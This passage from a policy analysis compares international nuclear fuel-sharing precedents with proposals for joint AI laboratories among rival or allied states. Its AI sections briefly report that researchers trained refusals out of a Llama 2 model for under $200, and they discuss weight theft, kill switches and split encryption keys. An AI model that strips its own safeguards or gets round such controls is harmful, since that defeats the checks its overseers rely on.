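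Another explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms. Soviet documents now available suggest that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

The veto clause alone is the least convincing explanation for the Soviet rejection. Without it, Baruch's plan would still have let foreigners survey any part of a closed and secretive country and run its mines. The Soviet complaint about the majority is more convincing. The consultants had suggested that the Security Council might oversee the authority, which would have given Moscow more protection than Baruch's version did.

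But the order of the steps would probably have defeated any version of the plan. Moscow had no way to hold the Americans to a promise to disarm at the end, and had good reason to think it could build its own bomb before then. It also had little reassurance from American politics, since in July 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. It is hard to see Congress handing the country's enrichment plants to an international body a few years later.

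Nobody created the authority, so its effect on the rivals' behaviour remains theoretical. Smaller groups of countries later shared enrichment plants and fuel, but mostly as allies or customers rather than rivals.

### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge designs

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop gas centrifuges together. These are fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier, more common form. The British government owns a third of their company, Urenco, the Dutch government owns a third, and two German utilities share the rest. Urenco has plants in all three countries and a later one in the United States. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and has to agree before the technology goes to anyone else.

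Urenco's shared ownership makes it hard for any one partner to divert a plant to weapons without the others noticing. This mattered most for West Germany, which had renounced nuclear weapons but whose neighbours remembered the war. The partners were already allies, however, so Urenco's survival is weak evidence that shared ownership could slow a race between enemies.

Urenco was less successful at keeping its technology secret. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. Two years later he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant translating secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of companies that made the parts. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

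Sharing helped make the theft possible, because German designs had to be translated for Dutch engineers. But Khan had stolen drawings rather than a working plant, so Pakistan spent years buying parts, building centrifuges and getting them to run before it had material for a weapon. Western governments learned of the effort during those years and had a chance to stop it, but failed.

Urenco's owners have since supplied centrifuges to plants in France and the United States on a "black box" basis, meaning the customer gets the enriched uranium but has no access to the machines' design. This arrangement protects the technology better than the original partnership did, and leaves the customer more dependent on the supplier.

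### Eurodif and the fuel that Iran never received

Iran joined such a bargain as a customer. Eurodif, a French-led company founded in 1973, built an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. In 1975 Iran bought a 10 per cent stake through a joint company with France, and the Shah lent a billion dollars towards construction. In return, Iran could buy a tenth of the plant's output, but France did not share the technology.

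After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped paying Eurodif and asked for its loan back. When it later wanted the fuel, France refused to supply it. The two governments settled in 1991, and France repaid about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium.

France could point out that Iran had broken off the deal first and that the supply contract had since run out. But Iranian officials often cite Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Iran needed fuel to run a reactor, and as a shareholder it could not make a plant on French soil deliver any once the French government had decided against it. It got its money back only after more than a decade.

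### A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has tried to make such refusals less damaging. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The reserve can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to run one large power reactor for about three years. Donors gave roughly $150 million to set it up and run it for its first 20 years. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million of this on condition that governments gave twice as much.

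To draw on the bank, a country must have lost its supply and be unable to get fuel on the market or from another government. It must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The agency must have found no diversion, and its board must not be considering any question about the country's compliance. The country then pays the market price. These rules are fixed in advance so that suppliers cannot add political conditions during a crisis.

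No country is known to have used the fuel bank since the IAEA stocked it in 2019. The bank may be deterring cut-offs, since a supplier gains less by cutting off a customer who can turn to a reserve. But the commercial market has also supplied nearly everyone who wanted fuel, so the bank has not really been tested. Its rules exclude a country with an open compliance dispute, such as Iran, which has the strongest reason to fear a cut-off. For other countries, the bank offers three years of fuel for one reactor, which is modest compared with what a national enrichment plant could supply.

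Kazakhstan has agreed that the IAEA owns the uranium and has agreed to let shipments leave. Because the country is landlocked, the agency also made transit agreements with Russia and China. Shipments from a neutral host may therefore depend on its more powerful neighbours as well as on its own good faith.

### A consortium with Iran

Diplomats have repeatedly suggested that Iran should enrich uranium with its neighbours. Foreign partners would see what a joint plant produced, while Iran could say it had not given up enrichment. In February 2026 four Iranian officials described one such plan to the New York Times, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Iran would suspend most nuclear work for three to five years and then join a regional consortium. It would dilute its highly enriched uranium in stages and enrich only to 1.5 per cent, for medical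 research.

Other Iranian sources told the Guardian that nobody had ever raised the idea of a consortium, according to VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*. American and Israeli strikes began a war before the end of the month. In April, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament gave another version, reported in Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026). He claimed that Iran, the United States and Saudi Arabia were going to form a consortium inside Iran to dilute the uranium, but Washington withdrew.

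By the autumn, the reported bargaining was mostly about Iran's existing stockpile and what it could enrich by itself. The IAEA puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons, according to Business Standard's *Iran reviewing Qatar's proposals on nuclear deal with US amid war*. In September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) described an offer to dilute this material and transfer it to a third party. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the security chief later repeated that the uranium would stay in Iran.

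In November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed an Al Arabiya report that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 per cent on Iranian soil. Less than two weeks later, Al Arabiya reported that the United States wanted written guarantees against any future enrichment and that talks had stalled, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Both Al Arabiya reports rely on unnamed sources. On 1 December, Qatar, one of the mediators, was still trying to revive the talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). No regional enrichment consortium exists, and there is no sign of an agreement to create one.

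Much of the difficulty is where to put the plant. If it were in Iran, the government could expel its partners and keep the equipment. Expelling them would be a clear warning, as in the 1946 plan, but Iran would start much closer to a bomb than if it had no plant. If the plant were abroad, Iran would again depend on a host that could refuse to deliver fuel. Black-box centrifuges would slow the spread of technology to a new host, but Iran already knows how to build its own centrifuges.

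### Where AI differs from uranium

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. Some proposals for a joint AI laboratory would have an international authority own all such centres. The existence of any other centre of that size could then be a warning in itself.

The line would be harder to enforce for AI than for uranium in 1946. Uranium then had few commercial uses, so a ban on private mining would have disrupted few businesses. Ordinary businesses now rely on advanced chips, and an authority could realistically claim only the largest concentrations of them. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb also changes slowly, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as researchers improve their methods. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in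 2024 that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level had been halving about every eight months. A size limit that covered every dangerous project one year could therefore miss some the next.

The biggest difference is what a thief can take. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned during training. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them leaves the original in place, so there may be no missing stock or seizure to alert anyone. Khan left with plans for machines that Pakistan still had to build, whereas someone who leaves with a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

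Those chips still matter because a thief with a few machines could not run nearly as many copies of a model as a large developer can, or easily train the next one. Control of compute would limit what a stolen model could do, even though it could not undo the theft. Training models to refuse dangerous requests is a weaker counterpart to denaturing, because people who hold the weights can often train the refusal away. Removing the denaturant from nuclear fuel would have taken an industrial plant, but in 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues trained the refusal out of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

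Assured supply also works differently for AI models than for nuclear fuel. An owner can let others use a model over the internet without giving them the weights, much as Urenco sells enriched uranium without revealing its centrifuges. But a reactor can run for a year or more on fuel already delivered, while access to an online model can end within seconds. A reserve like the one in Kazakhstan could hold computing time for customers who had lost access, but it could not supply a limited amount of a model, because a customer who received the weights could keep using and copying them indefinitely.

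This also complicates the idea of spreading plants among rivals. Each country would need its own data centre and copy of the latest weights if a seizure in one country were to leave the others no worse off. Every extra copy would give spies another place to steal the weights, and a government that already had a secret copy would gain less by openly seizing the data centre.

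## A joint AI laboratory of rival states, and the precedents of CERN and IIASA

Rival states could keep a single copy of a model's weights in a laboratory they own together, instead of spreading the weights among several countries, which could give spies more places to steal them. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The name is popular partly because it can mean several things.

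An article in TIME used "CERN for AI" to mean a laboratory that would be the world's only advanced AI facility. Chatham House, a London research institute, discusses an international body that would study the safety of other developers' models and might not build its own. European politicians often mean a well-funded public laboratory that would make Europe less dependent on American companies. A safety institute or a European laboratory might be useful, but neither would bring the leading developers together, as three more detailed proposals would.

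### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty to set up a single laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. The United States and China might lead the project, and any other country could join. The laboratory would be in a neutral, secure location. They give Singapore as an example because it has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both powers. Member states would support the laboratory, though the paper does not specify how they would share the cost.

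Members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) calculations. Each government would order its cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to block larger training runs, and members would check one another's enforcement. They would also refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and look for designs that were just as capable but provably safe. It would build stronger models only after finding such designs. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait. The race would end because no other team could legally compete and overtake the laboratory while it waited.

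The limit is low. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023, could reach it in about a month at typical efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 20 times as much computing as the limit allows. If methods keep improving at the rate described earlier, a model like GPT-4 would come under the limit in about three years. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore keep lowering it, which would mean policing smaller and more numerous groups of chips every year.

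Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that not every member could see the research. Many countries would join the ban and share in the results, beginning with scientific advances such as new medicines, while a small group of vetted researchers did the sensitive work. A country with no researchers in that group would be a part-owner without control, like Iran in Eurodif. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

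### Brundage's project: security first, then power

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketches a project that could grow without a ban at the start. Brundage used to work at OpenAI. He would begin with a small coalition of companies and countries and have it do four things, roughly in this order:

1. Design chips and data centres so secure that nobody could secretly remove a model's weights.
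2. Work together on safety, with companies attacking one another's models to find faults, and agree on how much risk to accept at each increase in capability.
3. Pool computing, engineers and research secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. Give the world access to the results, including weaker versions of the strongest models.

The United States would ideally lead from the beginning, with its closest intelligence allies and the countries that supply the chip industry, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Brundage thinks the coalition cannot put off the question of China for long, and hopes every country will eventually join. Members would pool their resources in a project that might span several sites.

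One company might start by committing 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3 per cent. Members could also make promises that took effect only once enough others had signed. This handles the problem of who goes first better than either government's offer in 1946, because nobody has to take a large risk in one step. But most of the computing would remain outside the project and in the race for a long time, and a partner's small contribution would reveal nothing about what it was doing with the rest of its compute.

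Developers could still train less capable models outside the joint project. Brundage leaves open whether a competing frontier project would break any law, since that would depend on how far the coalition had got. He mainly hopes that the joint project would get so far ahead that it could slow down for safety without anyone catching up. He worries about who would control the project, and would separate the power to decide what the AI does from the place where it runs. A country with its own secret project might vote to slow the shared one, so he suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random.

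### OpenSeek: a merger of American and Chinese laboratories

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would start with the two main rivals by merging a leading laboratory from each, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they call OpenSeek. They observe that a model costs almost nothing to copy, so whichever country was ahead could end the race by giving the other its best model. They propose a merger instead because the country that was behind would have no way to know that it had received the best one.

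Both governments would put their AI investments into OpenSeek to keep it ahead of every competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. Since each country would have the latest model, neither could use it to dominate the other. Goldstein and Salib do not name a site or propose banning training elsewhere.

They add the demanding condition that the two countries split the computing used to run AI models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times as many chips could run 10,000 times as many copies of a model. If the split applied to all the world's compute, the United States has a reported 74 per cent and, even if China owned everything else, would have to give up almost a third of its share, which few American politicians would vote for.

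The other weakness is that OpenSeek would guarantee each country a minimum level of AI but would not stop any country from going further. A secret American or Chinese laboratory could take OpenSeek's newest model, add its own improvements and keep the result secret. It would need only a small private advance to get ahead, because its rival would have supplied half the groundwork. Joint staff would make it harder to hide a better model inside OpenSeek, but they would not necessarily know about one built elsewhere.

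| | MAGIC | Brundage's project | OpenSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs, perhaps led by the US and China | The US and allies, then China, eventually all countries | The US and China |
| Location | A neutral site such as Singapore | Perhaps several sites, none named | Not specified |
| Funding | Member states, with no formula | Pooled by companies and governments | Both governments |
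| Training outside | Banned above 10^24 calculations | Allowed below the frontier, undecided at the frontier | No ban |
| How racing should end | Nobody else may build advanced AI | The project gets too far ahead to catch | Both powers receive each new model |

### A joint laboratory as a condition for lifting limits

Some recent work reverses Brundage's order. Countries would first limit AI development and set up a joint project later, as part of ending the limits. Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a cautious AI project under global monitoring should be one necessary condition for ending such limits. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined this idea together with other possible conditions.

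Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed on a limit on the computing used to train any one AI. Only the joint project could exceed this limit. He rates the condition high on verifiability, because governments can easily see whether such a project exists. He rates it middling on accuracy, because a joint project might make safety research easier without showing that the next model is safe, so someone would still have to decide when to go further.

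He gives it low marks for precedent and for preserving national sovereignty. Governments have rarely, if ever, coordinated on this scale, and they might not want to create a body that could become powerful relative to any one of them. If the agreement also required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limits in place for everyone by staying out.

Finke recommends keeping the limit for five years, with or without a joint laboratory, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances a member could leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

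A joint laboratory created under an effective limit would avoid much of the trouble with OpenSeek, since no national laboratory could legally exceed that limit. But governments would have to agree on the limit and how to verify compliance before they got any benefit from the laboratory.

### CERN and the physics that nobody could weaponise

CERN's founders had an easier task. After the Second World War, European physicists wanted accelerators that no single European country could afford. Twelve countries founded the laboratory in 1954. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and most decisions need a simple majority, so a large contributor can't dictate to the others.

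CERN worked because particle physics was expensive and had little immediate use. Governments could share discoveries without giving up a weapon or a market. A joint AI laboratory would lack both advantages, because private companies can already pay for frontier data centres and an open publication rule would give the laboratory's most valuable results to every competitor.

CERN did not unite the main rivals of its time, the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither was a founder, and the Soviet bloc set up its own joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow. CERN may have helped former enemies in western Europe work together again, but most of them were also joining military and economic alliances, so it is hard to credit the laboratory with much of the change.

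CERN cooperated with the Soviet Union during the Cold War without admitting it as a member. The two made their first formal agreement in 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). By early 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

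Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and 12 days later CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023 the council decided to let its five-year agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. CERN (2023) announced that all relations with Russian institutions would end on 30 November 2024, but Russian citizens who worked for institutions elsewhere could stay. About 90 scientists found jobs at such institutions. CERN issued no new passes to people from Russian or Belarusian institutions, according to Meduza (2024), a Russian news outlet in exile.

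The break was incomplete because CERN kept its separate agreement with the Dubna institute. A Ukrainian physicist told Physics Today that the institute has 16 member countries but gets nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its staff from Russia. Existing joint work could continue, but nobody could start new projects. Supporters of this exception thought it kept future cooperation possible. Opponents answered that the institute worked with dozens of Russian organisations sanctioned for military procurement.

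CERN could afford to lose Russia because it spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year and had to replace only 2.3 million francs a year for running experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs in total. A laboratory with two equal owners would lose half its money and perhaps half its staff if a similar crisis made one of them leave. For the United States and China, that crisis could be a blockade of Taiwan. The departing researchers would also know how to build the most advanced AI in the world, and their government would have a strong reason to put them to work on it immediately.

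### IIASA and the long argument about where to put it

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a closer precedent than CERN, because the Americans and Soviets founded it together. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study large problems that cross several fields, such as energy supply. President Lyndon Johnson's officials came up with the idea for the institute in 1966 as a way to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. A group chaired by Dean Acheson first suggested it. An earlier Acheson committee had issued the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy.

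Johnson gave the job to McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser. His Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the prime minister's son-in-law. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes six years of talks in which politics caused more problems than the research. West Germany did not want East Germany to take part as a full equal, while Moscow wanted to raise East Germany's standing. The Soviets missed the first meeting of experts, in June 1968, as tensions rose over Berlin, but the talks continued after the invasion of Czechoslovakia that August.

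The founders made IIASA formally nongovernmental so that both German states could take part. Its members were scientific academies and similar bodies, so a government could fund the institute without recognising every other government behind it. Twelve of these bodies, including one from each German state, signed the charter in London in October 1972.

The choice of site took years as well. American negotiators preferred London or Paris because they expected to find more good researchers there, and the American academics they consulted ranked Vienna very low. In 1969 the negotiators reached an oral agreement on a Soviet chairman, an American director and a British site. By May 1970 the Soviets were pressing for Vienna. They liked Austria's neutrality, low living costs, tax treatment and infrequent strikes. Austria eventually provided a palace at Laxenburg, just outside the city. Its willingness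 to supply a building helped to settle the argument, as did its neutrality.

In 1970, Soviet negotiators gave the Americans a confidential paper hinting that they might join IIASA only if it was exempt from the American embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets dropped it. IIASA could study pollution, hospitals and traffic without the best American computers, but a joint AI laboratory would need the advanced chips that Washington now tries to keep from China, so Washington could not ignore the same request.

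The White House withdrew its support for IIASA in 1982, as relations with Moscow worsened, and restored it in 1990. In between, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private body, maintained the American membership. The institute's nongovernmental form had made it easier to found and helped it survive. It has remained open to countries at war with each other, and its website lists both the Russian Academy of Sciences and Ukraine's academy as members. China decided to raise its contribution from 2026, according to IIASA (2026).

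IIASA says it helped scientists from East and West understand one another, which is plausible, but there is no sign that it slowed the arms race. By the usual estimates, the Soviet nuclear stockpile more than doubled between the signing of the charter and the mid-1980s. The institute studied subjects such as water pollution, so this is not a criticism of it, but it limits what AI developers can learn from the example. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted better relations before their officials agreed on the institute, so it looks more like a result of reduced tension than a cause.

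### When the owners disagree about the future

If a joint laboratory succeeded and two countries owned one powerful AI that acted for both, they would have to tell it how much weight to give each country's interests. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if both countries have the same beliefs, they can choose fixed weights, such as half each, and have the AI maximise the weighted total. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that fixed weights are not best when the countries' beliefs differ.

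"Best" here means Pareto-optimal, so no other plan would look better to one owner without looking worse to the other, with each judging by its own beliefs. To follow such a plan, the AI must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the AI has since observed, so priority shifts towards the owner whose predictions prove more accurate.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If a robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that plan before they see the cake. Under this plan, the robot starts by giving Alice's and Bob's interests equal weight, then multiplies each weight by the probability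 that person gave to the colour that appears. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, a ratio of nine to one. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake and Bob none, because that scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, against 10 for an equal split.

The same thing could happen with two countries. Suppose A thinks a new reactor design has an 80 per cent chance of working, while B thinks it has a 40 per cent chance. They start with equal weights. If the design works, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so A now has two-thirds of the AI's priority. If it fails, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and B has three-quarters. Before the test, each country expects to end up with 58 per cent of the priority on average, so both would sign.

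If A is right about three such questions in a row, its weight is eight times B's, and B is left with 11 per cent. In the earlier joint-project example, the weaker partner stayed only if its share of the prize was above 19 per cent, and the stronger one only if its share was above 44 per cent. The comparison suggests that a weak partner would want to leave after its third wrong forecast and a strong one after its first, although priority inside an AI is not quite the same as a share of a prize. A plan that looks best to both countries when they sign could therefore give one of them a reason to defect later.

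Critch and Russell recognise this difficulty and say their result could make negotiations more successful, provided the owners would still honour the contract after the bets are settled. The owners could set a minimum weight for each side, but the plan would then look less attractive at the start, just as always halving the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each instead of an expected 27.

The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their minds in response. It does not model owners who keep some control over the AI after it starts, as governments would surely insist on doing. OpenSeek avoids most of the problem by giving each country its own version of the model. That makes sharing easier to accept, but each country could then use its version against the other.

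### Would partners steal from each other?

A joint laboratory would bring each country's best researchers into daily contact with people who might report to a rival intelligence service. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* notes that involving more actors could make information security harder. The theft from Urenco shows that even close allies can lose secrets this way.

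Goldstein and Salib reply that leaks between the partners would be good, because both sides are supposed to have everything. This is right as long as neither has a better laboratory at home. Otherwise, knowledge would leak from the joint laboratory to the national one, and none would come back. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide researchers into separate groups, monitor their private lives and forbid them to do similar work after leaving. Such a contract might hold in Singapore, but neither the Chinese nor the American government would be likely to enforce it against a researcher who came home to work on a domestic project.

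Brundage would also divide knowledge of the laboratory's methods so that no one person could take them all. He admits that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, in which case he would rely on the laboratory's larger supply of computing power. If the partners had put most of their chips there, a secret project would remain slow even with stolen methods.

The espionage objection also depends on what a joint laboratory would replace. Several companies now hold valuable models in large data centres that, according to Brundage, are not cut off from outside networks. One very well-protected site could be safer, even with a few spies inside. The objection is therefore strongest against a joint laboratory that leaves large amounts of computing under national control, as Brundage's would in its early years.

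### One more racer

If other developers can continue as before, a joint laboratory may become another competitor. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team to two bitter rivals raised the risk of disaster. A new public laboratory could do the same, even if its founders meant well.

OpenSeek would do better on this count because it merges two existing teams. But the American and Chinese companies left out would face a competitor with two governments behind it, and they might cut their safety work to keep up. Pooling research would also speed up the joint laboratory's work. Brundage himself expects AI progress to speed up once his coalition starts pooling its resources for more capable systems.

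He replies that a big enough lead would let the project be careful whatever the others did. This holds in the model in principle, but in the same example, when the rivals are bitter and everyone's capability is public, the leader takes every precaution only if its lead is at least two-thirds of the entire range of capability. The joint project would first have to gain that lead, probably through the kind of race it was meant to prevent.

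A ban on outside work is a more reliable answer. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, relies on a worldwide limit on computing to keep the laboratory out of a race. That limit would stop the competition even without the laboratory.

### Should inspection come first?

This leads some critics to call a "CERN for AI" a distraction. Politicians find a new public laboratory the easiest version to support, because building is more popular than banning, but it would probably lag behind the companies and slow nobody down. Merging all the leading developers under a ban might make AI much safer, but it would need political will and enforcement that governments have so far failed to provide. These critics would rather campaign for agreed limits and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which wouldn't require American and Chinese companies to merge.

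Their argument about timing is persuasive. MAGIC needs members to verify one another's bans from its first day, so its supporters can't postpone inspection either. Building the laboratory first would use up money, chips and diplomatic effort while the race went on. Safety research under international ownership might still be worthwhile, and Chatham House suggests such a body could get researchers access to models from several companies at once. But the companies would have to agree to that access, or governments would have to compel it, and neither would slow a company determined to win.

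Even if inspectors could verify the limits, every country would still want the powerful AI it had agreed not to build, and the longer the limits lasted, the more a government might hope to gain by breaking them. Alongside inspections, a joint laboratory might reduce that temptation by slowly developing some of the benefits countries had given up and sharing them among those that complied.

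## AI projects pooled among allies or middle powers

Allies could share an AI laboratory more easily than the United States and China, whose governments would have to pool their most valuable technology despite distrusting each other. But an allied project would leave out at least one main rival. It would end the race among the developers it merged, but it might also move faster than any of them had alone, which would give an excluded rival a new reason to hurry.

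### Intelsat as a model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, has drafted a treaty for a coalition of democracies. The coalition's nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because leaving it out of the founding group might make it easier for China to buy in as an ordinary member.

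Members would need the project's approval to use more than 10^27 calculations to train a model, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

One model for a pooled AI project is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built such a network alone in the early 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country chose to share the project partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to stop the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

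Votes depended on telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from the other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If the members could not agree on matters such as budgets or launches within 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 per cent, which Canada, Japan and Australia held between them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

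Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. New agreements in 1973 weakened American control by capping the American vote at 40 per cent and starting to take management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

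Intelsat shows that allies will join a project one country dominates, but it provides little evidence of how an excluded rival would react. The Soviet Union set up its own network in 1971, which stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so Moscow had little use for an international system. It also had no reason to think that Intelsat threatened its survival. Another difference from AI may be that Washington accepted a smaller vote because its technical lead was widely expected to shrink. Forethought concedes that a country whose lead in AI was growing might refuse to do the same.

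### Who could overrule Washington?

Under the AI treaty, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not attacked members or trained frontier models without permission, would share 10 per cent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote.

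The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

The United States could meet the first of those tests alone if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, because it would then have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. This is easy to miss because the founders together hold 67 per cent, which suggests that the United States would need all of them or some outside support. The allies' protection therefore depends on the requirement for six founders to agree, which the draft treaty leaves out.

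Forethought adds physical checks in case the United States tries to take over. Half the computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking the whole would take six of them. One method uses a curve that takes six points to determine, just as a straight line takes two. Encryption protects a stored model, but the model has to be unlocked to run, and half the chips running it would be on American soil.

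The author has doubts about the proposal, including whether the United States would accept the kill switches. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the proposal, the author is increasingly unsure whether such a project is desirable. The author now thinks it more likely than before that AI improving its own software will have fairly modest effects, and that commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the main safety problems. Either would weaken the case for replacing private companies with an untried and possibly bureaucratic organisation.

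### Belfield's partnership and the sale of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. He compares it with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies received different levels of access depending partly on what they paid. That programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. The partnership would develop in five phases:

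1. Governments and companies agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a data centre, train a frontier model with thorough safety tests, and give members access to it.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they build a larger centre for each new generation, roughly every one to two years.
4. They bring the remaining private and national frontier projects into the partnership.
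5. They negotiate monitoring and verification with adversaries.

In Belfield's fourth phase, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. After moving on to the next generation, the partnership would pass its old chips to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries. Belfield would still allow projects outside the partnership, but they would have to use older hardware. Under a separate agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

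This is easier to enforce than a promise not to train large models, because so few companies can make the chips. But until the fourth phase, the partnership would add another frontier developer to the race. It would reduce the number of competitors only after several years of trying to catch up with them.

Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its partners. The partners' main leverage would be the threat to leave. This leverage could be considerable, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. In theory the allies could withhold both and build AI without the United States. Belfield doubts they would, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

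### A project without either superpower

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a joint project for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. They fear that these countries will otherwise either have to depend on American or Chinese AI, which a foreign government could cut off, or avoid it and fall behind.

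In October 2025 the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, China about 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries combined 79,000. Even if those other G7 countries had pooled everything, they would have had about a third as much compute as China. These figures come from Epoch AI's database of known clusters, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.

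Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A group of rich countries could afford one such run and cluster, but staying at the frontier would cost much more because each generation takes several training runs and many failed experiments. The projections may also be too low, since they put the leading run of 2026 at about $1.1 billion, while Amodei had expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

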